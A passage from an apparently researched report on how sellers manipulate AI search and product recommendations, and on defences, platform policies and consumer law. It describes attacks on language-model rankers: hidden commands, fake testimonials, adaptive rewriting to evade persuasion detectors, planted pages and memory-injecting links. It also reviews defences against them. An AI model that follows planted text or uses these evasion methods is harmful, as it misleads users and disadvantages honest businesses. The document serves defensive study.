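A much simpler defence is an instruction in the prompt. Bagga and colleagues told their ranking models to rank manipulative product descriptions lower and to list the questionable ones. They tried 14 kinds of attack, including fake awards, invented testimonials and hidden commands. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of them, and the flagged descriptions usually dropped in rank. DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini were more lenient.

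The tests also included an attacker that could adapt. Over six rounds, a model revised four sets of instructions for rewriting product descriptions, trying to raise the product's rank without getting the description flagged. Averaged over 20 combinations of instructions and ranking model, the flag rate fell by 60 percentage points and the product's rank improved by 2.2 places. One set initially demanded extreme superlatives, and every model flagged all the descriptions written with it. After revision, its flag rate was below 8%. In rankings by GPT-5, which gave no feedback during the revisions, its average effect went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

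The researchers find this encouraging because the revised instructions call for neutral, factual prose and the final gains are small. A defence is useful if it makes attackers write like careful technical editors. But a neutral tone doesn't make a claim true, and the clause gives the model nothing to check claims against. The researchers call the clause a minimal baseline.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for persuasion more systematically. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, unfavourable comparisons with rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice the strongest device decides. If its score m is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is at least

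0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

and the system flags anything that reaches 0.55. A listing with one device at 0.8 gets 0.59 and a flag, while one whose strongest device is at 0.7 gets 0.53 and usually passes. The system moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason, so a seller has something specific to appeal against.

In a test on 1,152 texts made with CORE, the method that revises a text until its product ranks first, SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoned comparisons and 96.2% of the fake reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three. In a smaller test, paraphrasing or shortening every listing blocked a similar share of attacks but did more harm to honest sellers. SCI-Defense cost only 0.6% of honest items their top-three place, while the two simpler methods cost between 4.0% and 4.5% of them theirs.

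It did much worse on manipulation that doesn't rely on argument. It caught 70% of listings with invented quotations, but only 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those with a more authoritative tone. It caught just 1% of the texts that claimed a product suited every conceivable user. On web pages, which the Denver adviser has, it caught 50% of the reasoned comparisons and 77% of the fake reviews.

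Length explains part of the success. The CORE texts had a median of 4,444 characters, against 1,240 for honest ones, so a simple length check separated the two about as well. After the researchers shortened the attacks, the length check failed, but the persuasion scores still separated most of them from honest texts. At its normal setting, though, SCI-Defense stopped few of the shortened attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Shortening also made the attacks less effective, with the promoted items reaching the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases instead of 51%.

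Three of the four researchers behind SCI-Defense also worked on CORE, and one is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the defence. They are candid about its failures, but it still needs testing by people who built neither the attack nor the defence. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and was the main judge, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize.

### Treating sources as votes

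*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a defence that doesn't try to identify bad pages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) The model answers the question from each page, or small group of pages, separately, so a planted page can't affect how it reads the others. In one version, software counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, and the model writes its reply from the keywords that recur.

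The simplest form is a majority vote. Suppose eight of ten pages are honest and two are planted. Five of the honest pages lead the model to name adviser A, two lead it to name B and one leads it to name C. The planted pages can raise B's total to four at most, so A wins whatever they contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

On factual questions, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On questions about current events, it answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of those questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a planted page contained.

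Recommendations are much harder to protect this way, because honest sources often disagree. If eight honest pages each recommend a different adviser, two planted pages that name the same adviser win the vote. Xiang and colleagues also point out that no defence of this kind can work unless useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. In a data void there may be no honest pages.

RobustRAG also discards a lot of useful detail. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *ReliabilityRAG*. Their system also answers from each page separately, but then checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. It breaks ties in favour of pages the search engine ranked higher. The model then reads the remaining pages in full.

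When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten pages using this method, its score was 80.1 out of 100, and 79.0 when the lowest-ranked page contained a hidden instruction. The hidden instruction changed the score from 61.2 to 61.4 with RobustRAG, and from 81.0 to 9.8 with no defence.

The method could backfire on a question like "Who is the best financial adviser in Denver?" If eight genuine pages each recommend a different adviser, they all contradict one another, so two planted pages that recommend the same adviser would form the largest consistent set. If the user asks for several good advisers instead, the answers may not contradict one another, and the system would have no basis for removing any page. The tests covered factual questions and biographies, where both problems are probably uncommon.

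### Who is speaking

Voting would work better if each independent author had one vote, but AI search works with pages and websites, not authors. Liu and colleagues suggest three measures but have not tested them. They would limit how much any one website can contribute to an answer, give less weight to recent posts from sites that anyone can join, and watch for near-identical posts published around the same time.

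Limiting each website is a poor substitute for limiting each author, because it would group together thousands of customers on Reddit but fail to restrict an agency that posts on ten clients' blogs. Liu and colleagues also warn that limits could worsen answers to narrow questions, for which one specialized website may be the only good source.

*ANTIDOTE* (2026) merges claims from reviews about the same feature of a product, so that repeating a claim doesn't give it extra weight. The same idea could stop a sentence copied across ten blogs from counting ten times, without anyone having to find out who owns them. But it would also discount independent agreement, and fifty clients who separately praise an adviser's honesty are better evidence than one. A system would have to distinguish such agreement from copying, which is easy for identical sentences and hard for paraphrases.

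People also discount what others say about themselves. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes psychological research on "epistemic vigilance", the capacity to monitor how reliable a speaker is and what they want. In SafeGEO, the nearest test of this for product recommendations, Wen and colleagues tried five instructions against misleading seller pages. The table shows how often a flawed product reached the top three.

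| Instruction to the model | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands found in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Give a reason and citations for each choice | 64.6% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Compare claims across all the sources | 68.1% | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
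| List the evidence for and against claims before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Having the model compare claims across sources, which keeps a seller's page from dominating, helped by at most 11.5 points. Making it list the evidence before ranking helped far more, presumably because a contradiction is harder to overlook once written down. Even then, flawed products reached the top three much more often than the 3% to 13% seen with truthful pages. Asking for reasons and citations was unreliable. It made two of the models worse, and on Gemma it cut the share of top-three lists that contained a best answer from 67.9% to 50.0%.

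Discounting what firms say about themselves hurts new firms most. An adviser who opened last month has little besides her own website, while an established rival has press coverage and years of reviews. If AI search ignores her claims about herself, she has a stronger reason to pay someone else to make them.

### When half the flagged pages are honest

When manipulation is rare, detectors look more accurate than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages are manipulated, and a filter flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It catches 45 manipulated pages and misses five, but it also flags about 47 of the 950 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged pages are honest.

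The chance that a flagged page is manipulated depends on how common manipulation is:

P(manipulated, given flagged) = 0.9m / (0.9m + f(1 − m))

where m is the share of pages that are manipulated and f is the share of honest pages the filter wrongly flags.

| Manipulated pages | Flagged pages that are manipulated, if f = 5% | The same, if f = 1.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15% | 43% |
| 5% | 49% | 80% |
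| 20% | 82% | 95% |

The 1.2% column uses the false-alarm rate that Yu and colleagues measured for SCI-Defense. Nobody knows which row describes the web, and the right row probably differs between questions about hot tubs and questions about hospitals. A company that tests a filter on a collection in which half the pages are attacks will therefore learn very little about how many of its flags will be wrong in use.

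What the system does with a flag matters as much as the error rate. Moving a page from second place to fourth is a small injury if the model still reads it. Removing it can make a small firm disappear. If the filter flags 5% of honest pages at random, a firm with a single page has a one in 20 chance of losing its only source, while a firm with three pages has about a one in 8,000 chance of losing all of them. (A firm's pages often share a style, so false flags would cluster and the gap would be smaller.)

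An appeals process would help, but a firm must first know it has a problem. A marketplace can notify the shops that sell through it. If an AI search system ignores an adviser's page without telling her, she sees only that chatbots don't mention her, which was probably already true most of the time.

### Optimizers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence. GEO Defender's code is public, so an optimizer could run drafts through its reranker and publish the version that scores best. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack, so their 6.20% result may hold only against current attack methods.

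*Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes a method for changing text so that it ranks higher while readers perceive less intent to manipulate them. The paper presents the method as a way to protect trust and includes steps to keep the facts consistent. A dishonest firm could already use the same approach to lower its score on a persuasion detector.

RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows about the defence, but only up to a fixed number of planted pages, so the obvious response is to plant more. Liu and colleagues bought 13 posts from a vendor for $14. Pages that reach the top ten for a contested question must cost much more, and the defence depends on that cost staying high.

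Defences can also create a new way to hurt a rival. If AI search penalizes a firm whenever suspicious praise for it appears on other websites, a competitor can publish clumsy praise for the firm to trigger the penalty. It would be safer to ignore the suspicious page and still count the other evidence about the firm. The manipulator then gains nothing from the page but also faces no penalty, so the deterrent is weaker.

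### Design proposals without tests

Some proposals would change what the chatbot tells the user, for instance by looking up every doctor or adviser in an official register before showing the name. This check would have removed most of the doctors that models invented in Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, and a false register entry is much harder to create than a blog post. The check also treats small firms reasonably well, since a one-person practice has the same kind of entry as a large one.

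Software should do the register lookup, because asking the model to prefer official websites has a weak effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 21% of citations led to trusted websites when the prompt listed them, compared with 12% without the list. A lookup can also produce errors, such as rejecting a real hospital that has changed its name. It gives little information about quality, and many products have no register.

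Chatbots could also show who wrote each source, with a note such as "published by the company it recommends". This would work for Shopify's lists but not for secretly paid posts. If the model sees the label too, it may affect the model's choices. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models that choose products, hotels or papers for users, and every model favoured some sources over others. When one item came from a favoured source and its rival from a disfavoured one, the models still chose the first about two-thirds of the time even if it met one fewer requirement. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and relabelling an item with a favoured source made the models choose it more often.

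Prominent source labels could disadvantage a small shop on an unfamiliar site and reward anyone who can use a famous site's name. But if the system hides all information about the source, the model can't discount self-praise. A possible compromise is to tell the model only whether the author is a seller, a customer, a reviewer or a regulator, and show the full name to the user. Researchers could test this by comparing results for the same items under each kind of label.

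Another possible defence is to ask the question many times and report how often each name appears, such as "named in 6 of 20 answers". This would make a screenshot of one favourable answer less persuasive and stop users from treating a near tie as a clear win. Ibrahim and Zaki's searches cost about 8 cents per question, so 20 runs would cost roughly $1.60, though a company could spread that cost by reusing the results for common questions. Twenty runs is still a small sample, so a count of six is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%.

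The recurrence of a name across repeated answers measures only how consistent the system is. If a planted page turns up in every search, the adviser it promotes will appear in 20 of 20 answers, and the count will make her look better than a single answer would. New firms could gain a little if the chatbot also listed names that appear only occasionally, since a single short list usually omits them.

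A chatbot could also give criteria instead of naming a winner. For financial advice, it might explain how fees and commissions differ, how to read the official register and what to ask at a first meeting. An unknown adviser who meets the criteria would have a better chance than in a ranking with famous names. Optimizers would then try to influence the criteria, for example by publishing guides that say every good adviser has a certificate that only the optimizers offer. Many users would also find the answer unhelpful because they would still have to find an adviser themselves.

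The last proposal is to decline to rank private individuals. This makes sense for neighbours or classmates, who never offered themselves for comparison. But doctors and advisers offer services to the public, and patients have good reasons to compare them. If the rule covered them, users could ask for the best practice instead of the best doctor. Large clinics would stay on the list, while a doctor who works alone under her own name might disappear from it. A company considering the rule could test for this effect by asking the same questions with and without the rule and counting the one-person practices in the answers.

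## What developers, platforms and regulators have done

If the Denver adviser secretly pays a blogger to call her the best, Google can demote the blog, and a consumer regulator can act against her for hiding the payment. Neither is likely to act until someone discovers the payment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public promises about advertising concern money paid to those companies, not to bloggers.

### Google's spam policy

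Google defines spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into featuring content prominently. In May 2026, it added wording about AI responses as an example within that definition, and described the addition as a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates*.

Google may rank sites that break the policy lower or remove them from results. It detects violations with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. These sanctions work only on people who own a website they want to keep in Google's results, so an agency that posts on other people's sites has little to lose. A page that Google removes can still appear in ChatGPT, whose search rarely returns the same pages as Google's.

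Google's more specific rules suit old search spam better than GEO. For example, its link rule forbids paying for links, or for articles that contain them, unless the link is tagged in the page's code so that Google doesn't count it. All of the rule's examples involve links, but a chatbot can pick up a name from plain text. If the adviser pays for a mention without a link, Google would have to rely on its general definition of spam.

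The policy doesn't mention self-ranking lists either. Google forbids "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. That could cover a company with 300 near-identical lists, but the rule would be hard to apply to an adviser with only one.

Another Google rule covers outside content placed on a well-known site mainly to benefit from that site's standing. It exempts press release services and forums, two places where marketers plant praise. Since August 2026, the consequences have depended on the searcher's location. Google can penalize the offending pages in searches made outside the European Economic Area, but in searches made inside it, Google may only treat the pages as separate from the host site and rank them on their own merits. Some site owners can take the dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

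Since April 2026 Google has also been able to take manual action based on spam reports from the public. This gives competitors an alternative to the retaliation in Hu's model of the optimizers' dilemma. An adviser who spots a rival's fake articles can report them instead of publishing her own. But she has to notice them first, and advisers could also file false reports about honest rivals, which Google's reviewers would have to recognize.

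Google's policy forbids automated queries without its express permission, including those that check rankings. This may make manipulation harder to study, because an auditor who wants hundreds of repeated answers from AI Overviews needs Google's consent, human volunteers or a data supplier.

### Whether Google's enforcement works

The most detailed evidence comes from Lily Ray, a search consultant. For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 questions of the form "best [category] software" on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June 2026. Google produced an Overview for 80 of them. The Overviews cited companies' self-ranking lists 323 times, and in 224 of those citations (69%) the Overview did not recommend the company that wrote the list.

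In many of Ray's examples, Google's answer recommended the rivals named further down a company's list. Google cited lists of project-management software published by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi, but recommended Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion. Ray concludes that Google now separates the sources it cites from the firms it recommends, and that a small company's list can count in its competitors' favor.

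That conclusion goes further than her data. The rivals were famous brands that Google might have recommended anyway, and the data don't show how often the companies would have appeared without their lists. If Google recommended five of the 30 brands in a category, a brand picked at random would have a 17% chance of being recommended. The self-ranking companies in Ray's data were recommended 31% of the time. They may do better than average for other reasons, but a 69% failure rate does not rule out that the lists help.

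The 69% also can't be attributed to the May clarification, because Ray pooled answers from before, on and after that date. Her data contained 184 self-ranking pages, so she must have counted some pages more than once. She acknowledges that outsiders can't easily tell why Google recommends one firm over another.

By October the proportion left out had reached 83%, according to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). A rise from 69% to 83%, together with fewer citations, would fit stricter treatment by Google. Rijo points out that Ray has a commercial stake in the subject, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has penalized.

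PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*, however, describes a broader sample in which companies' own lists gained visitors during 2026. (The two 38% figures measure different things.) It also mentions data from the tracking company Peec that show no demotion of self-promoting lists in citations by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot or Google's AI products.

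Both sets of findings could be right if Google acted only against a narrow group of publishers, since a company with a single list might then have seen no change. Around 20 January, months before the clarification, dozens of sites with many self-ranking lists began to lose search traffic. Ray examined more than 40 of them. Some had hundreds or thousands of such articles, but most had also mass-produced other pages with AI, so the lists may not have caused the losses.

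Google has continued to tighten its enforcement. Rijo counts four spam updates (changes to Google's spam-detection systems) in the first nine months of 2026. Montti (2026) writes in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* that site owners' reports suggest the August update targeted mass-produced AI pages. Some firms seem to be adjusting. Ray found that Shopify, which once had more than 100 articles naming itself the best, appeared to be deleting many of them. Fear of a penalty could explain the deletions, but so could bad publicity, since The Atlantic had just written about the lists.

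Google still has to judge pages by their purpose. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is hard to stop at the source.

### Microsoft's protections

When Microsoft published its finding that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, it also listed four safeguards for its Copilot assistant and Azure AI services.

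| Safeguard | What it does | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt filtering | Blocks known patterns of injected instructions | New wording may not match a known pattern |
| Content separation | Distinguishes the user's instructions from outside content | The button puts the company's text where the user's own request belongs |
| Memory controls | Let users see and delete what the assistant has saved | Users have to suspect something and look |
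| Continuous monitoring | Looks for new kinds of attack | Some users may meet an attack before Microsoft does |

Some attacks that once worked no longer do, which suggests that Microsoft's protections have improved, but the company gives no figures for how many attempts they stop or how many harmless requests they block. The protections cover only Microsoft's own products, although the links the company found targeted several companies' assistants.

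Microsoft also published queries that employers' security staff can use to search email, Teams messages and records of clicked links for URLs that open an assistant with a request to remember something. People who click such links at home have no security staff to run these queries.

It also advises users who doubt a recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. This might expose a crude instruction, but it is a weak check. In Gillani and Baig's experiment, the models' stated reasons for choosing a doctor almost never included list position, although it affected their choices.

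### How OpenAI and Anthropic separate answers from advertising

OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains in general terms how ChatGPT picks products. The factors are the user's question and saved preferences, data from sellers and other third parties, OpenAI's safety rules, and answers the model generated before using any new search results. That last factor is model memory, which favors well-known brands. OpenAI doesn't publish the factors' weights and says only that they depend on what the user asks for.

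ChatGPT also writes labels for some products, such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". *OpenAI Testing New Product Labels On ChatGPT Results* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a test of others, including "best all-rounder". OpenAI warns that the labels are neither guarantees nor verified statements, and it doesn't verify reviews or ratings. A seller could easily print "ChatGPT's best all-rounder" on a box without the warning.

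OpenAI says that its product results are not advertisements. One copy of its help page adds that partnerships don't influence the results, but another copy omits this. It isn't clear which copy is current, and the different wording doesn't prove that OpenAI changed its practice. Whether partnerships influence the results matters because Shopify, for example, supplies its merchants' product data to ChatGPT and is also a partner in OpenAI's advertising business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A partnership can help a merchant even if ChatGPT ranks products impartially, because more complete data makes a product easier to recommend. Merchants that don't use Shopify can apply to send their data directly.

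OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to adults in the United States on its two cheapest plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads don't influence answers, and that each ad is labelled as sponsored and visually separate from the answer. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, earlier chats and the user's past reactions to ads. By August, it had extended ads to countries including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan.

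In February OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health and other sensitive or regulated topics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that it began to allow some health and finance ads in August, and counts four changes to the advertising rules since March. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what the user wants from the whole conversation and advertisers then compete in an auction.

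Ads let firms openly buy attention they might otherwise seek through paid blog posts. But they don't replace GEO, since an unlabelled recommendation costs less per customer if it works, and buyers may trust it more. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which let users chat with a business's sponsored agent after clicking its ad. These agents resemble the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, where more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book even with a warning and labels.

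An outsider could check part of OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions on the plans with ads and on the more expensive plans without them, then comparing how often advertisers appear in the answers. Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive, because advertising money could influence the answers on every plan.

Anthropic made a broader promise in *Claude is a space to think*, which Vice's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free* dates to 4 February 2026. The company says that Claude will carry no ads, that advertisers won't influence its responses, and that it won't place products users didn't ask for. This removes one reason for Claude to favour a firm, but it can't stop firms from influencing Claude through the pages it reads.

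These promises are voluntary and bind only the company that makes them. They still have some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

### How to get an error corrected

A person who finds a false statement about herself in ChatGPT can ask OpenAI to keep it out of future answers. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* requires proof of identity, links to the relevant chats and an explanation of why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. The applicant doesn't need a ChatGPT account.

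OpenAI weighs a request to remove personal information against freedom of expression and the public interest. It is more likely to keep information about an adviser's professional role, particularly if it helps users judge her services. OpenAI also says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so she has to provide the evidence. A court decision in her favour would help a great deal, but a request based on a dispute with a former client over bad advice might fail.

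Even if she succeeds, the original page stays online, and other chatbots can still use it. She can object to a false claim that she lost her licence, but she can't use the process to get onto a list or to demand that ChatGPT recommend her as often as an equally good rival.

OpenAI wrote this procedure for individuals. A firm can report incorrect product information through a menu on the listing, and anyone can rate an answer or fill in a general reporting form. OpenAI does not promise that any of these reports will lead to a correction.

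OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* states that the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 98.6% of them in whole or in part. That rate probably overstates how often OpenAI corrects false descriptions of people by ChatGPT. It covers all requests to correct personal data, which would include a user's wrong account details, and a request completed "in part" may leave the main complaint unresolved.

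European law gives people a stronger basis for such requests. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations must keep personal data accurate, and people can demand correction or, in some circumstances, erasure. These rules apply to the developer even if someone else planted the falsehood. The GDPR doesn't protect companies, although it may cover a one-person practice if the data identify its owner.

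Language models are hard to fit into this scheme because they have no single entry to edit. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, noyb said OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, claiming that correction was impossible. OpenAI now invites people to request "a correction or removal" in its privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Removal is probably easier, since a filter can block a statement without changing what the model learned. But for a professional, being left out of an answer may be nearly as bad as being described incorrectly.

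### Measures by the sites that marketers use

Wikipedia's terms of use require people who edit for pay to disclose their employer and client. Unlike most of the other rules, this one binds the editor directly and covers true statements as well as false ones. However, volunteers have to find the violations, and some editors ignore the rule, as the covert edits paid for by the London firm show. The English Wikipedia also lets administrators quickly delete articles that a chatbot evidently wrote and nobody reviewed, which removes careless work but doesn't catch a skilled edit of one sentence.

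Reddit bans spam and vote manipulation across the site, and each community's volunteer moderators add their own rules. These rules deter new accounts more than old ones, as moderators found when they suspected peptide companies of buying posts from established users. The Codesmith allegations also suggest that, because Reddit's system depends on moderators, it offers little protection if a moderator is a competitor.

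Google counts spam that users post in a site's forums and comments as a violation, even though it accepts that the site's owner often doesn't know about it. In October 2026 it extended its guidelines to a new category of this spam, according to *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* (Montti, 2026). Penalizing the site gives its owner a reason to remove planted posts, but it can also hurt a small forum that can't afford moderators.

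Ray found that Reddit, YouTube and Forbes were among the websites Google's AI Overviews cited most for questions containing "best", and that Reddit's share of citations had grown substantially. As that share grows, a post planted on Reddit becomes more valuable, and the site's unpaid moderators have more manipulation to defend against.

### Consumer law

Consumer laws mostly predate AI search, but several fit seeding quite well.

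| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024 | Reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product; passing off a review site that a firm controls as independent | The firm, and anyone who writes or sells the fake reviews | Promotional text that doesn't pose as a customer's opinion or an independent review |
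| FTC Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023 | Hiding a payment or other connection that would affect how people judge an endorsement | Advertisers, endorsers and agencies | A chatbot that repeats the praise without the disclosure |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Fake consumer reviews; undisclosed payment for editorial content or for a higher place in search results | Sellers, and search services for their own paid results | Promotion aimed at business customers |
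| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on reviews took effect in April 2025 | Fake reviews and hidden incentives for reviews | Sellers, and sites that don't take reasonable steps against fakes | Promotion aimed at business customers |

The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each knowing violation of its review rule, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC's Endorsement Guides have less force than the rule because they only explain how the agency interprets the general ban on deceptive advertising.

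Under the Guides, if the adviser pays a blogger to praise her, both should disclose the payment, perhaps at the foot of the article. They would then comply even if ChatGPT left the payment out of its answer.

Lists in which a company ranks itself are harder to judge. A company that puts its name on its list isn't pretending to be independent, so the FTC's rule on sham review sites probably doesn't apply. American courts also tend to treat "best" as a boast that no sensible buyer takes literally. But a made-up test result in the list is a factual claim, and a competitor can sue over it under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. European law is stricter about comparisons, requiring an advertisement that identifies a competitor to compare relevant, verifiable features objectively, even if it is aimed at businesses. Many software companies' lists might fail that test if a competitor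 thought a case was worth bringing.

A newer question is whether quoting a chatbot in an ad counts as an endorsement. The FTC defines an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser may be, or appear to be, a person, group or institution. "ChatGPT's first choice in Denver" seems to fit, although nobody at OpenAI holds that opinion. Even if it doesn't, the ad is probably deceptive under the general ban on deception if ChatGPT put the adviser first in 2 of 20 answers and she presents one of them as its consistent answer.

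The SEC's marketing rule also requires registered financial advisers who advertise a third party's rating to give its date, name who produced it and disclose any payment for it. These requirements cover ratings from people or firms that produce them in the ordinary course of business, so a chatbot's answer to one question may not qualify. The rule's general ban on misleading advertisements applies either way. Advisers aren't specifically required to disclose how many times they asked the chatbot, which is what a client would most need to know about a screenshot of its answer.

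In China, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids firms to promote themselves with false or misleading claims, and forbids others to help them by organizing fake sales or reviews. The law could therefore apply to the vendors, and Liu and colleagues found eight serving the Chinese market. As elsewhere, the law is easier to apply to an invented customer than to an accurate article with an undisclosed sponsor.

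### Defamation

Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. Unlike the GDPR, it protects companies as well as people. Whoever wrote a page containing such a statement can be liable, and claimants have begun to test whether a developer is also liable when its chatbot makes or repeats one.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the first major American decision on defamation by an AI chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The court found that the journalist had not believed the statement, that ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, and that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss. People harmed by a statement that readers did believe could have a better case.

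Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Walters couldn't show this kind of loss in his defamation suit against OpenAI, but Wolf River would still have to prove that the Overview caused the cancellations.

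Defamation law does not cover most of the harms that rankings cause. Leaving the Denver adviser off a list, or ranking a worse adviser above her, does not defame her. The United States also protects opinions, so a forum post calling a firm's courses a waste of money would usually be lawful, even if a competitor wrote it and a chatbot repeated it to prospective students.
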